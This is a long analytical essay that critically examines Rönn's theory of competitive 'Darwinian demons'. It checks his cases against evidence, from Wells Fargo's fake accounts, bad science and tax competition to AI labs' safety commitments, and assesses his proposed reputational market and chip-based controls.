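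By the 1990s, at least, dust blown from the heaps was no longer the main source of lead exposure in Picher, although the book presents it as the main one. EPA's monitors there found no airborne lead above the national limit, and the agency concluded that the only serious route was swallowing contaminated soil, which small children do when they play. People had used chat as gravel for driveways, fill in residential areas and soft ground for playgrounds. ATSDR, the federal agency that studies toxic sites, listed old paint as a possible source alongside the mine waste. But garden and yard soil in Picher held about ten times as much lead as soil in Afton, a town outside the mining area.

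Rönn blames the pressure for profit, not the mine managers, who just wanted to get the ore out quickly while it was selling well. The history fits his view but doesn't prove it. More than 200 mills were running between about 1918 and 1930, so there was plenty of competition. But showing that competition caused the damage would require evidence of mines that went out of business because they handled their waste carefully. A single company that owned every mine would probably have dumped its chat too, since dumping was cheap and nobody charged for the harm. EPA also told the US Department of the Interior, which oversaw mining leases on Quapaw tribal land and could not go bankrupt, that it might be liable.

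### Evolution or analogy

A forum reader suspected that Rönn was using "evolution" only as an analogy. Rönn gave his fullest answer a year later, when the host Spencer Greenberg asked him a similar question on Clearer Thinking's *Darwinian Demons* (2025). He said that selection applies literally to companies and countries, which pass on strategies and laws, often in written form, such as charging advertisers per click or recognising companies as legal persons.

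That is enough to make it more than a figure of speech, but some cases are clearer than others. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on whether AI systems evolve by natural selection, separates textbook cases from marginal ones, such as an empire that spreads by conquering its neighbours but has no offspring. The essay puts most weight on whether selection is blind or guided. This distinction is awkward for Rönn. He explains the short-sightedness of demons by pointing out that natural selection can't look ahead, but a board of directors can. If a board copies a rival's harmful practice anyway, the explanation has to include something about the board, such as how long its members expect to stay or who suffers the harm.

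Rönn also tends to treat three processes as one: harmful firms outliving careful ones, firms copying a harmful practice from a successful rival, and managers doing what they are paid to do. If 30 of 100 firms cut corners and 50 of the careful firms fail, 30 of the remaining 50, or 60%, cut corners. If no firm fails but 30 careful firms start cutting corners, the share is also 60%. The industry's average standards fall equally in both cases, so researchers have to follow individual firms to tell which happened. Even that may not show whether the firms that changed copied a rival or each responded to the same new reward.

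Hanoi's rat bounty was purely a case of people responding to a reward. The cheating could spread without any honest rat-catcher going out of business, and officials could remove the incentive to cheat by ending the bounty. A practice that spreads because careful firms fail is much harder to stop from inside any one firm, since a manager who gives it up may cause that firm to fail too.

### Wells Fargo's sales targets

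Rönn told The Jim Rutt Show that the American bank Wells Fargo measured success by new accounts, tied bonuses to them and might fire employees who opened too few. Staff began opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Criminal and Civil Investigations* reports that the bank admitted to most of this and to more serious misconduct. Between 2002 and 2016, employees forged signatures, created PINs for debit cards nobody had ordered, and moved customers' money into accounts the customers didn't know about. Some changed customers' contact details so that the bank's satisfaction surveys wouldn't reach them. The heads of the retail division knew about the misconduct by 2002. An internal investigator called it a "growing plague" in 2004, but the division kept its targets.

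If competition between banks caused the unauthorised accounts, other banks should have opened them too. Wells Fargo's rivals were also under pressure from investors, and Wells Fargo had publicly promoted its success at selling extra products to existing customers. After the scandal, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, reviewed more than 40 other banks. According to American Banker's *Banks took wide-ranging actions to head off more sales abuses*, the OCC looked at 500 to 600 million new accounts from a three-year period and found about 10,000 unauthorised ones, or roughly one in 55,000. Wells Fargo identified about 3.5 million potentially unauthorised accounts among some 165 million, or about one in 47.

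The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since one counts suspected cases and the other confirmed ones. The number for the other banks is also uncertain. The Hill's *Bank regulator* reports that Joseph Otting, the head of the OCC, put it at less than half of about 20,000 problem accounts, while Reg Report's *Otting* (2018) reports that he said less than a fifth. The OCC sent the other banks 252 formal notices of things to fix, and American Banker's *Wells Fargo not alone* reported several systemic problems that the regulator did not plan to publish. Senate Democrats complained that nobody outside the OCC could check its conclusions. Still, even if the review missed 99 of every 100 fake accounts, the other banks' rate would be less than a tenth of Wells Fargo's.

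The case is therefore good evidence that incentives are powerful, but not that selection operated between banks. But selection may have operated inside the bank. If employees who refused to cheat missed their targets and left, while those who cheated were promoted, the workforce would have become more dishonest without anyone changing their behaviour. That would be a demon in Rönn's full sense, but personnel records would be needed to show it.

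Cheating did the bank little good in the end. Besides the $3 billion, it paid $185 million in 2016, and the Federal Reserve stopped it from growing beyond its 2017 size until June 2025. Rönn often points out that companies treat fines as a cost of doing business, and the retail division's leaders regarded fake accounts that way. They underestimated the cost, but the first large penalty took 14 years to arrive.

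### Goodhart's law and bad science

Wells Fargo is also an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." Rönn told Rutt that this happens because faking a good score is often easier than doing the work the score is supposed to reflect.

Rönn's main example is scientific careers. Universities and funders often judge researchers by their *h*-index, which is the largest number *h* such that the researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. (Rönn said it also depends on who cites the papers, but the standard version doesn't.) Researchers can raise it by making better discoveries, which is slow, or by running many analyses and publishing whichever looks significant. If they run 20 independent tests of effects that don't exist, using the usual 5% threshold, the chance of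 at least one false positive is 64%. Rönn adds that he still trusts scientists more than anyone else, which is why he wants the incentives fixed.

Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath showed in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016) that all of this can happen without deliberate gaming. In their model, 100 laboratories test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true, and gain credit for publishing positive results. Labs that put more effort into each study make fewer false discoveries but finish fewer studies. From time to time an old lab closes and a successful one produces a new lab, which inherits the successful lab's methods with small random changes. The new labs represent those run by a professor's former students.

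If every lab in the model has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a lab at the starting level of effort has a false positive rate of 5%, and 36% of its positive findings are wrong. A lab at the minimum level has a false positive rate of 67%, and 88% of its positive findings are wrong. But the minimum-effort lab completes 60% more studies and publishes almost nine times as many positive results, so it has more successors. In the simulations, effort fell to the minimum. When labs also checked one another's findings, and lost a lot of credit if a finding failed, the decline slowed but didn't stop.

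In Rönn's own summary, the pressure to publish drives researchers to falsify results, which is a claim about incentives. Smaldino and McElreath's model is closer to what his theory needs, because nobody in it cheats, copies a rival or tries to raise a score. Methods get worse only because of which labs survive and reproduce. This is the clearest example of real selection in an institution, but it is a simulation. Their evidence from actual science is that studies in the social and behavioural sciences had on average only about a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and that this hadn't improved despite five decades of warnings. That fits the model, but it would also fit if researchers were simply responding to how universities hire.

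### The race to cut corporate tax

Rönn's political examples include gerrymandering (drawing electoral districts to favour one party) and tax havens. He argues that small countries cut taxes to attract capital, other countries follow, and governments end up with too little money for infrastructure, research and social programmes.

Data from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) support the first part of this. Across the countries they cover, the average corporate tax rate fell from about 28% in 2000 to about 21% in the early 2020s, and has since been roughly flat. Corporate tax revenue still rose, from roughly 2.7% of GDP in the average country in 2000 to more than 3% two decades later.

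Revenue can rise while rates fall only if taxable profits grow. Dividing revenue by the rate gives a very rough estimate that they rose from 10% of GDP to 15%. Profits have grown, governments have removed some exemptions, and some business owners have incorporated to pay the lower rate, which costs governments income tax. At the old rate, profits of 15% of GDP would have brought in about 4% of GDP, though companies might have moved or hidden some of those profits to avoid the higher rate. So tax competition may well have cost governments money, but average revenue hasn't shrunk in the way the phrase "race to the bottom" suggests.

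This happened because finance ministers watched their neighbours and responded, without any country having to disappear. Since it depends on copying and incentives, an agreement can change it. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinationals with revenues of at least €750 million. If a haven charges such a company 5%, another country, usually the one where the company is based, can collect the remaining 10%, so the haven gains nothing by going below 15%.

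Dozens of countries have applied the rules since 2024. The United States objected, and in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt multinationals with American parent companies from the main cross-border rules. Those companies still owe any minimum tax that a country charges on profits made within its own borders. The minimum tax is a Darwinian angel by Rönn's definition, but like the smaller fine in the fishing game, it may be too weak to work on everyone.

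### Three arms races

Rönn thinks the same logic drives three global races. In the race for resources, societies that exploit nature ruthlessly grow richer and stronger than those that don't. This leads to the race for power, because in a finite world a society needs weapons to take and hold resources. He traces the development of weapons from stone axes, which could kill one person a minute, to nuclear bombs. The race for intelligence serves the other two. It once gave countries a reason to set up public schools, and now gives them a reason to build AI. Rönn considers AI the most dangerous thing to compete for because it could speed up the invention of everything else, including engineered viruses.

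Rönn and Rutt also discussed how small risks add up. If the chance of nuclear war is 2% a year, the chance of at least one in a century is 87%. At 1% a year, a figure Rönn attributes to the risk researcher Seth Baum, it is 63%. These calculations assume that the risk stays the same every year, but countries can change it. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 now. A few states have opted out, including South Africa, which built a small arsenal and dismantled it, although Rönn writes that at some point a state "cannot simply choose to opt out".

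Rönn's example of an unavoidable race is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists believed they were competing with Germany. In 1942, however, the German army gave up on building a bomb quickly, so the Americans were responding to a rival they imagined. An imagined rival can be just as dangerous as a real one, but better information could in principle have slowed the Americans down. It couldn't slow down a mouse's evolution, because a mouse's colour doesn't depend on what it believes about hawks.

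### Who would buy an ethical AI?

Rönn argues that learning to build AI that reliably acts ethically wouldn't be enough, because buyers might prefer something else. He told Rutt that a chief executive choosing between a system that maximises profit and one that serves human values will take the first or risk being fired, and that an army at war will take the system that wins. He added that choosing otherwise would arguably be illegal. The legal claim goes too far, at least for American companies, because American courts give directors wide discretion over how to serve shareholders. Buyers also have selfish reasons to want a system that tells the truth and follows instructions. Rönn's argument is strongest where the harm falls on someone other than the buyer.

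Rönn's evidence is *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2016 paper in *Science* by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan. By his account, most people agreed that self-driving cars should protect everyone, even at the passengers' expense, but were three times less likely to buy such a car themselves. The paper reports six online surveys of Americans. In one, 76% said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. People also said they would rather that others bought such cars while they themselves rode in one that protects its passengers.

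Rönn has the main finding right, but the "three times" seems to come from a different question. In the last survey, people rated their likelihood of buying a self-driving car at an average of 21 out of 100 if the government required it to sacrifice passengers in such cases, and 59 if it didn't. Some of that gap may reflect dislike of regulation. People were also giving opinions about cars that nobody could yet buy.

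Rönn wants governments to make the ethical choice the advantageous one, but the survey suggests that forcing it on people could put them off buying self-driving cars at all, a difficulty he doesn't mention. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that if the cars are safer overall, such a rule could delay their adoption and so cause more deaths than it prevents.

### Competition between AI developers

Rönn makes a similar argument about the companies that build AI. He told Greenberg that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement in 2023 comparing the danger of AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but none signed an open letter calling for a pause. A company that paused alone would lose investors and staff to the others. Each company can also tell itself that it is the responsible one, and that even skimping on safety tests is for the best if it helps it win.

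There is direct evidence that developers consider competition when they make safety promises. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need. The new version allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's policy had a similar clause. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it made little sense for the company to make such commitments alone while competitors pressed ahead.

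A clause shows only that a company expects it might have to yield to competition. Anthropic's change is stronger evidence, because the company actually gave up a commitment and named its rivals as a reason. Kaplan also had other reasons, including the difficulty of measuring the risks. Companies have also raised standards by copying each other. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own within eight months. In May 2025 Anthropic released a model with stricter protections against helping people make biological weapons, before it was sure they were necessary. OpenAI did much the same two months later.

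As with taxes, developers are changing their promises because of what they think rivals will do, and no careful company had to fail first. Anthropic has raised tens of billions of dollars while presenting itself as the safety-minded developer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors simply eliminate such companies. Shared rules might help, because companies that fear being undercut could agree to them, or accept them from a government, if they trusted that the others would be held to them.

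### Selected cases and individual blame

Rönn chose his cases because something had gone wrong in them. Such cases can show that a mechanism exists and how it works, but not how often competition does harm, because industries that stay honest under pressure don't become famous stories. Wells Fargo is more informative than Picher or Enron mainly because a regulator also examined 40 other banks. A proper test of the theory would select cases by the pressure companies faced, not by the outcome. For example, it might take every bank that set steep sales targets and count how many ended up with fake accounts.

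Rönn still holds individuals responsible for giving in to a pressure, along with the systems that reward them for it. At Wells Fargo, the retail division's leaders told the board that the fake accounts were the work of dishonest individuals and had nothing to do with the sales model. Blaming individuals protected the people who had set the targets. John Stumpf, the former chief executive, later accepted a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million fine, according to East Idaho News' *US government fines Wells Fargo $3 billion for its 'staggering' fake-accounts scandal*.

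## Rönn's proposals for making cooperation pay

### Nowak's five rules

In the fishing game, a large enough fine made keeping the quota the better choice. Rönn wants to make cooperation the better choice for companies and states everywhere, and he starts from "Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation", a 2006 paper by the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak. Nowak defines a cooperator as someone who bears a cost *c* to give someone else a benefit *b*. A defector bears no cost and provides no benefit, and so does better when everyone meets at random, as in the fishing game without a fine. Nowak describes five mechanisms that can change this, but each works only if the benefit is large enough compared with the cost.

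| Mechanism | Why cooperation can pay | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | Help goes to relatives, who may carry the same genes | *b*/*c* > 1/*r*, where *r* is relatedness |
| Direct reciprocity | The same two individuals meet again | *b*/*c* > 1/*w*, where *w* is the chance of another meeting |
| Indirect reciprocity | People help those known to have helped others | *b*/*c* > 1/*q*, where *q* is the chance of knowing someone's reputation |
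| Network reciprocity | Cooperators cluster together | *b*/*c* > *k*, where *k* is the average number of neighbours |
| Group (multi-level) selection | Cooperative groups grow and split faster | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*, where *n* is the maximum group size and *m* the number of groups |

Suppose helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 unit and raises the recipient's by 3. Selection then favours helping a sibling (relatedness *r* = 1/2), because the gain is more than twice the loss, but not a cousin (*r* = 1/8), for whom the gain would have to be more than eight times the loss. Unrelated partners can keep cooperating if the chance that they will meet again is more than one in three.

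Rönn thinks only indirect reciprocity and multi-level selection can work globally, because kin selection is limited to families, direct reciprocity to exchanges between two parties, and network reciprocity to small groups. He is right about families, but the network rule depends on how many neighbours each individual has, not on the size of the population, so a very large network can satisfy it if everyone deals with only a few partners. Direct reciprocity can also matter a great deal when the two parties are superpowers. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals by treaty without a world government to force them.

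Meeting the condition for indirect reciprocity lets cooperation survive once it is common but doesn't ensure that it can get started, a drawback the table doesn't show. Keep the cost at 1 and the benefit at 3, and suppose people know each other's reputations half the time and refuse to help known defectors. If a share *x* of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 2*x* − 0.5(1 − *x*) on average and a defector earns 1.5*x*. The cooperator's advantage is *x* − 0.5, so cooperation spreads only if more than half the population already cooperates. If people know reputations 80% of the time, the threshold falls to one in eight, but somebody still has to get the population past it.

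### Central enforcement and the European Union

For human societies, Rönn equates multi-level selection with a dominant global actor that makes rules and uses a monopoly on violence to punish defectors. In Nowak's model, by contrast, cooperative groups grow faster and split more often, and whenever one group splits, another dies out. For cooperation to evolve among 50 groups of up to 100 members, the benefit of helping must be more than three times the cost, and with ten such groups, more than 11 times. A single world authority would have no other group to compete with, so this mechanism couldn't operate.

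A world government might still make people cooperate, but, like the fishing fine, it would do so by changing what each individual gains from defecting. Nowak says that punishment can strengthen cooperation, but he doubts that it is a mechanism in its own right. The difference matters because competition between groups can weed out badly run ones, whereas a badly run world government would face no such competition. Jim Rutt made a similar point in his interview with Rönn, joking that he would favour world government once there were at least five worlds, so that people could compare them and move.

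Rönn's best example of voluntary centralisation is the European Union. He told The Jim Rutt Show that 14% of the world's countries had given up some sovereignty to join because access to the single market was worth it, and that the United Nations never had such a reward to offer. The EU shows that states can accept a common authority without being conquered, but it can shut non-members out of its market or charge them for access. A climate authority couldn't offer a stable climate as a reward for joining, because countries that do nothing to protect the climate benefit too. It would have to add a benefit it could withhold, such as trade.

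Rönn's other worry is tyranny. He cites Nick Bostrom's "High-Tech Panopticon", an imagined world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones so that officials can stop anyone about to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom presents this to illustrate a trade-off, not as a recommendation. Rönn adds that a state judged only on preventing catastrophes would, by Goodhart's law, sacrifice everything else people value. Still, he told Rutt he would like more central rules for shared problems such as nuclear weapons and microplastics, if people could vote on what the central authority did, and he has supported the EU's AI Act.

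### Ostrom's fishers and farmers

Rönn's choice between a central enforcer and a global reputation system leaves out rules that people sharing a resource make for themselves, which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied for decades. She and her colleagues collected cases of people sharing fisheries, forests and water. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had made informal rules about who could fish where and how, and none had a government manager. Of 25 irrigation systems run by farmers, 18 performed well, a higher rate than among government-run systems. Rönn's explanation that fishermen respect quotas because a state can fine or jail them is therefore true of some fisheries but not of fisheries in general.

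Ostrom also tested this in the laboratory. Eight people divided tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a shared resource that paid less as they overused it. The group would have earned the most by putting a total of 36 tokens into the shared resource, but standard game theory predicted they would put in 64. At first they put in even more. When the experimenters let them talk face to face, their joint earnings rose sharply, even though nobody could enforce the promises they made.

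The systems that lasted tended to have clear boundaries, rules that users helped make, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small and increased for repeat offenders. *Core design principles for nurturing organization-level selection* (Wilson, Philip and colleagues, 2020) connects these principles to multi-level selection. That would make them a better match for Nowak's mechanism than a world police force.

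The usual objection to Ostrom's principles, which *Tutorial. A Behavioral Analysis of Rationality, Nudging, and Boosting* repeats, is that they come from small communities managing natural resources. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a review that otherwise supports Ostrom, adds that the people involved need to know one another and communicate. For climate change, Ostrom proposed many linked efforts, from local to international, that could monitor and learn from one another. She argued in *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change* (2009) that a single global authority would be weak because countries would free-ride. Her findings may apply best to industries with few members. The handful of companies that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them have dealt with one another for decades, and in that respect they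 are more like the small communities she studied than the world's consumers are.

### How a reputational market would work

Rönn bases his own proposal on the fact that nobody makes anything complicated alone. His example is Andy George, a YouTuber who spent six months and $1,500 making a chicken sandwich from scratch. Nuclear weapons need uranium and advanced AI needs specialised chips, so a supplier, investor or skilled worker who refuses to cooperate can sometimes halt a whole project. Rönn calls these parties governance nodes. To help them decide whom to refuse, he proposes a reputational market, a prediction market that would score organisations by their expected effect on what people value.

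It would begin with a survey in which participants say what they value for its own sake and propose ways to measure it, such as life expectancy for health or the Freedom House index for freedom. Using several measures for each value would make the result harder to game. The answers would also set the weights, which may not be the ones Rönn would like. In a survey he cites of more than 2,100 people, only 19% placed high importance on reducing global suffering, which ranked 15th.

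Participants would then bet on outcomes, and accurate forecasters would make money. In Rönn's example, the market forecasts that a company called BigOil will emit 0.3 million tonnes of carbon in a year. That figure is an average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Rönn also gives BigOil a 5% chance of emitting more than 5 million tonnes, which accounts for at least 0.25 million of the 0.3 million tonnes. Forecasts like these therefore depend heavily on rare disasters, whose probabilities are the hardest to estimate.

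The market also forecasts that BigOil's pollution will take away 1,053 years of healthy life. Rönn gives a weight of 5% to each million tonnes of carbon and 10% to each thousand healthy years lost, so the score is 0.3 × 0.05 + 1.053 × 0.1 = 0.1203. A higher score means more harm here, although elsewhere he treats a low score as bad. For comparison, an invented rival emits 2 million tonnes but takes away only 100 healthy years.

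| | BigOil | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Carbon (million tonnes)** | 0.3 | 2 |
| **Healthy years lost (thousands)** | 1.053 | 0.1 |
| **Score with Rönn's weights** | 0.120 | 0.110 |
| **Score with the weights swapped** | 0.083 | 0.205 |

With Rönn's weights, the rival looks slightly better. If carbon gets 10% and healthy years get 5%, the rival looks more than twice as bad, even though neither company has changed what it does. The percentages also mean little without the units. If the 10% applied to each hundred healthy years instead of each thousand, BigOil would score 1.068 and the rival 0.2.

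The last step is to make the score matter by having anyone who did business with a badly rated organisation lose some reputation too. Rönn imagines an "Irresponsible AI Inc." that traders in the market think may enable a terrorist attack. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, would consider dropping it as a customer. If TSMC kept it, TSMC's own score would fall. ASML, the Dutch company that supplies TSMC's lithography machines, would then have to worry that pension funds might stop funding it because of its association with TSMC.

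How well this works depends on how much of a bad score passes to each business partner, and Rönn's summary doesn't give a rate. If each firm took on a tenth of its customer's expected harm, 100 points at the AI company would add 10 to TSMC's score, 1 to ASML's and 0.1 to the pension fund's, which would barely affect the fund. At a rate of 100%, the pension fund would score as badly as the AI company, and so would almost everybody else in a connected economy.

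A node also has power only if its customers can't buy from another supplier. AI suits the scheme unusually well because ASML is the only company that sells the machines for printing the most advanced chips. An oil company, by contrast, can usually replace a supplier of drilling equipment.

### Bets that nobody can settle

Rutt, who has followed prediction markets since the early 2000s, liked the idea but raised two objections on The Jim Rutt Show. One was that a bet needs a clear result. If traders bet on whether an OpenAI model will lead to a terrorist attack, somebody would have to decide what counts as an attack, and whether the model made a real difference or the attackers mostly used something else.

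Rönn agreed that this was hard. He suggested that police might find chat logs on an attacker's computer, and said that good practice for settling such bets would have to develop over time. If the company held the evidence, he would keep lowering its score until it disclosed what traders needed to know. Rutt proposed a second bet on whether the company would disclose enough. If it didn't, everyone's money on the main bet would be refunded. These ideas could work for something like BP's oil sales, which leave records, but not for human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

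The market's forecasts could also become less accurate because TSMC acts on them. Suppose traders put the risk of an attack at 20% and TSMC responds by cutting the company off. If no attack follows, the traders who raised the alarm lose money, even though they may have been right about the risk. Traders who expected TSMC to act would bet on safety from the start, and TSMC would then see no reason to act. Futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies by betting on their results, inspired Rönn's design and offers a way around this problem. Traders would bet on whether an attack will happen if TSMC keeps supplying the company, and get their money back if TSMC stops.

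A badly rated company could also bet in its own favour. Losing access to chips might cost it billions, so spending millions to improve its score could be worthwhile. Defenders of prediction markets reply that a manipulated price gives better-informed traders a chance to profit by correcting it. This correction works for bets that public evidence will soon settle, but much less well for the vague, distant risks that concern Rönn most.

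### No market price for values

Rutt's other objection was about the weights. Rönn hoped that competing markets would converge on similar scores, as bookmakers do on football odds. Rutt pointed out that bookmakers agree because of arbitrage, which is making a riskless profit from a difference in prices. Suppose one bookmaker charges 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if Arsenal wins, and another charges 40p for one that pays £1 if Arsenal doesn't win. Anyone can buy both for 90p and be sure of £1, and people will do this until the gap closes. But if one index scores BigOil at 0.120 and another at 0.083 because they weight carbon differently, no pair of bets makes money from the difference.

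Rönn conceded this, and said his book also separates factual claims from ethical ones. He suggested deriving weights from people's choices, as health economists do when they ask how many years of full health someone would give up to cure their blindness. He accepted that no method would be perfect, citing Arrow's theorem, which proves that no way of combining individual rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. His fallback is the wisdom of crowds. But crowds are good at guessing the weight of an ox partly because there is a correct answer, which may not be true of the ethical weights Rönn wants to derive.

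ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance issues, offer some evidence of how this might turn out. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 firms and found an average correlation of 0.54, which means one agency's ratings account for only about 29% of the variation in another's. A later paper co-written by Rigobon found an average of 0.36 in a different sample. Credit ratings, which predict a definite outcome (default), correlate at about 0.99 across agencies.

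Rönn criticises ESG rating agencies for their arbitrary weights, noting that Sustainalytics gives greenhouse gas emissions 24 times the weight that Refinitiv does. Yet Berg and colleagues attribute only 6% of the disagreement between agencies' ratings to weights. They attribute 56% to agencies measuring the same thing differently, for instance judging labour practices by staff turnover or by court cases, and 38% to agencies covering different issues.

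Rönn's market could help with measurement, because everyone betting on a stated number of tonnes has to use the same definition, and those who get the number wrong lose their bets. But the finding doesn't rule out Rutt's objection. Leaving an issue out amounts to giving it a weight of zero, so disagreement about what matters could explain up to 44% of the divergence, rather than 6%.

### Pension funds and the climate alliances

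Each firm in the chain cares about its score only if the next one does, so Rönn needs someone who cares from the start, and he suggests pension funds. They manage $51 trillion in OECD countries, and people who will retire in 30 years need a liveable world to retire in. He says companies care about ESG scores because pension funds do. That is a fair precedent for investors making a score matter, although by his own account ESG scores were easy to game. He also mentions that clients of Normative, his carbon accounting company, invited an average of 19 suppliers each to join its platform, but this doesn't show that the suppliers cut their emissions.

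The link from pension funds to ASML is weak for another reason. When a fund sells shares in a listed company, another investor buys them, and the company loses no money. ASML pays for its research mainly from sales and has spent billions of euros buying back its own shares. Pension funds can still vote against its directors, but they can't cut off its funding the way ASML could cut off TSMC's supply of machines.

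Climate finance has since been a hard test of the idea. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the largest American banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members had pledged to align their lending with climate goals. HSBC, Barclays and UBS followed, and the alliance shut down in October 2025. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left a similar group for asset managers in January 2025, saying that membership had led to legal inquiries from public officials. Within days, that group suspended its work, and later that year it issued a looser commitment that dropped its 2050 target.

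Some pension funds continued to favour responsible investment. In 2025 Britain's People's Pension cited it when moving £28 billion away from the asset manager State Street, as did the Dutch fund PFZW when it took about €14 billion from BlackRock. But PFZW's money was little more than a thousandth of what BlackRock manages. In 2024 a Texas schools fund had withdrawn $8.5 billion from BlackRock for the opposite reason, under a state law against firms that boycott oil companies.

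BlackRock lost some clients who thought it did too little about the climate and others who thought it did too much. Rönn's design assumes that pressure along the chain mostly pushes companies in the same direction. When powerful investors and governments disagree about values, a company may face a penalty whichever side it pleases, and its safest course may be to avoid public commitments.

### Chip controls and Lucid Computing

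The governance nodes with the most force so far are those that states control. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese companies could still rent these chips in data centres abroad, so a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for chips in data centres that supply those companies with significant computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. *The Business Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips abroad.

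This supports Rönn's claim that control of a scarce input can slow a project down. But the rule restricts companies based on their nationality rather than how much harm they are likely to do. A careful Chinese developer faces the same restriction on chips as a reckless one, while a reckless American developer doesn't face it. The rule gives neither reckless developer a reason to behave better, so it isn't an angel in Rönn's sense, though it might still reduce some risks.

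Rönn foresaw that China might retaliate by withholding minerals, and that mutual dependence could then push both sides to negotiate. China did tighten its controls on rare earths in 2025, and the two governments agreed to a one-year truce that autumn. But the truce was about trade, and the multinational AI consortium he hopes for has not followed.

Large-scale smuggling also undermines chip export controls, according to *Tracking AI Chips* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes vendors openly selling restricted Nvidia chips at a market in Shenzhen. The proposed Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have security features, which could include regular location checks. One such check times a chip's reply to a server in a known place. Since no signal travels faster than light,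 a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km from the server. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether technical controls like these can replace enforcement by institutions. Even if location checks worked perfectly, someone would still have to act on the violations they detected.

Rönn now works on this problem. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists him as chief executive and co-founder of Lucid Computing, and he remains on Normative's board. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026), the 15-person company raised $13 million in November 2026 for technology that uses evidence from the hardware to prove where an AI model ran. In Nowak's terms, this technology raises *q*, the chance of knowing whether someone has kept their word, for one narrow kind of promise. It does not require a survey of values or bets,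 but it does need customers who want the proof, and Nexithon describes the company as counting on regulators to create that demand.
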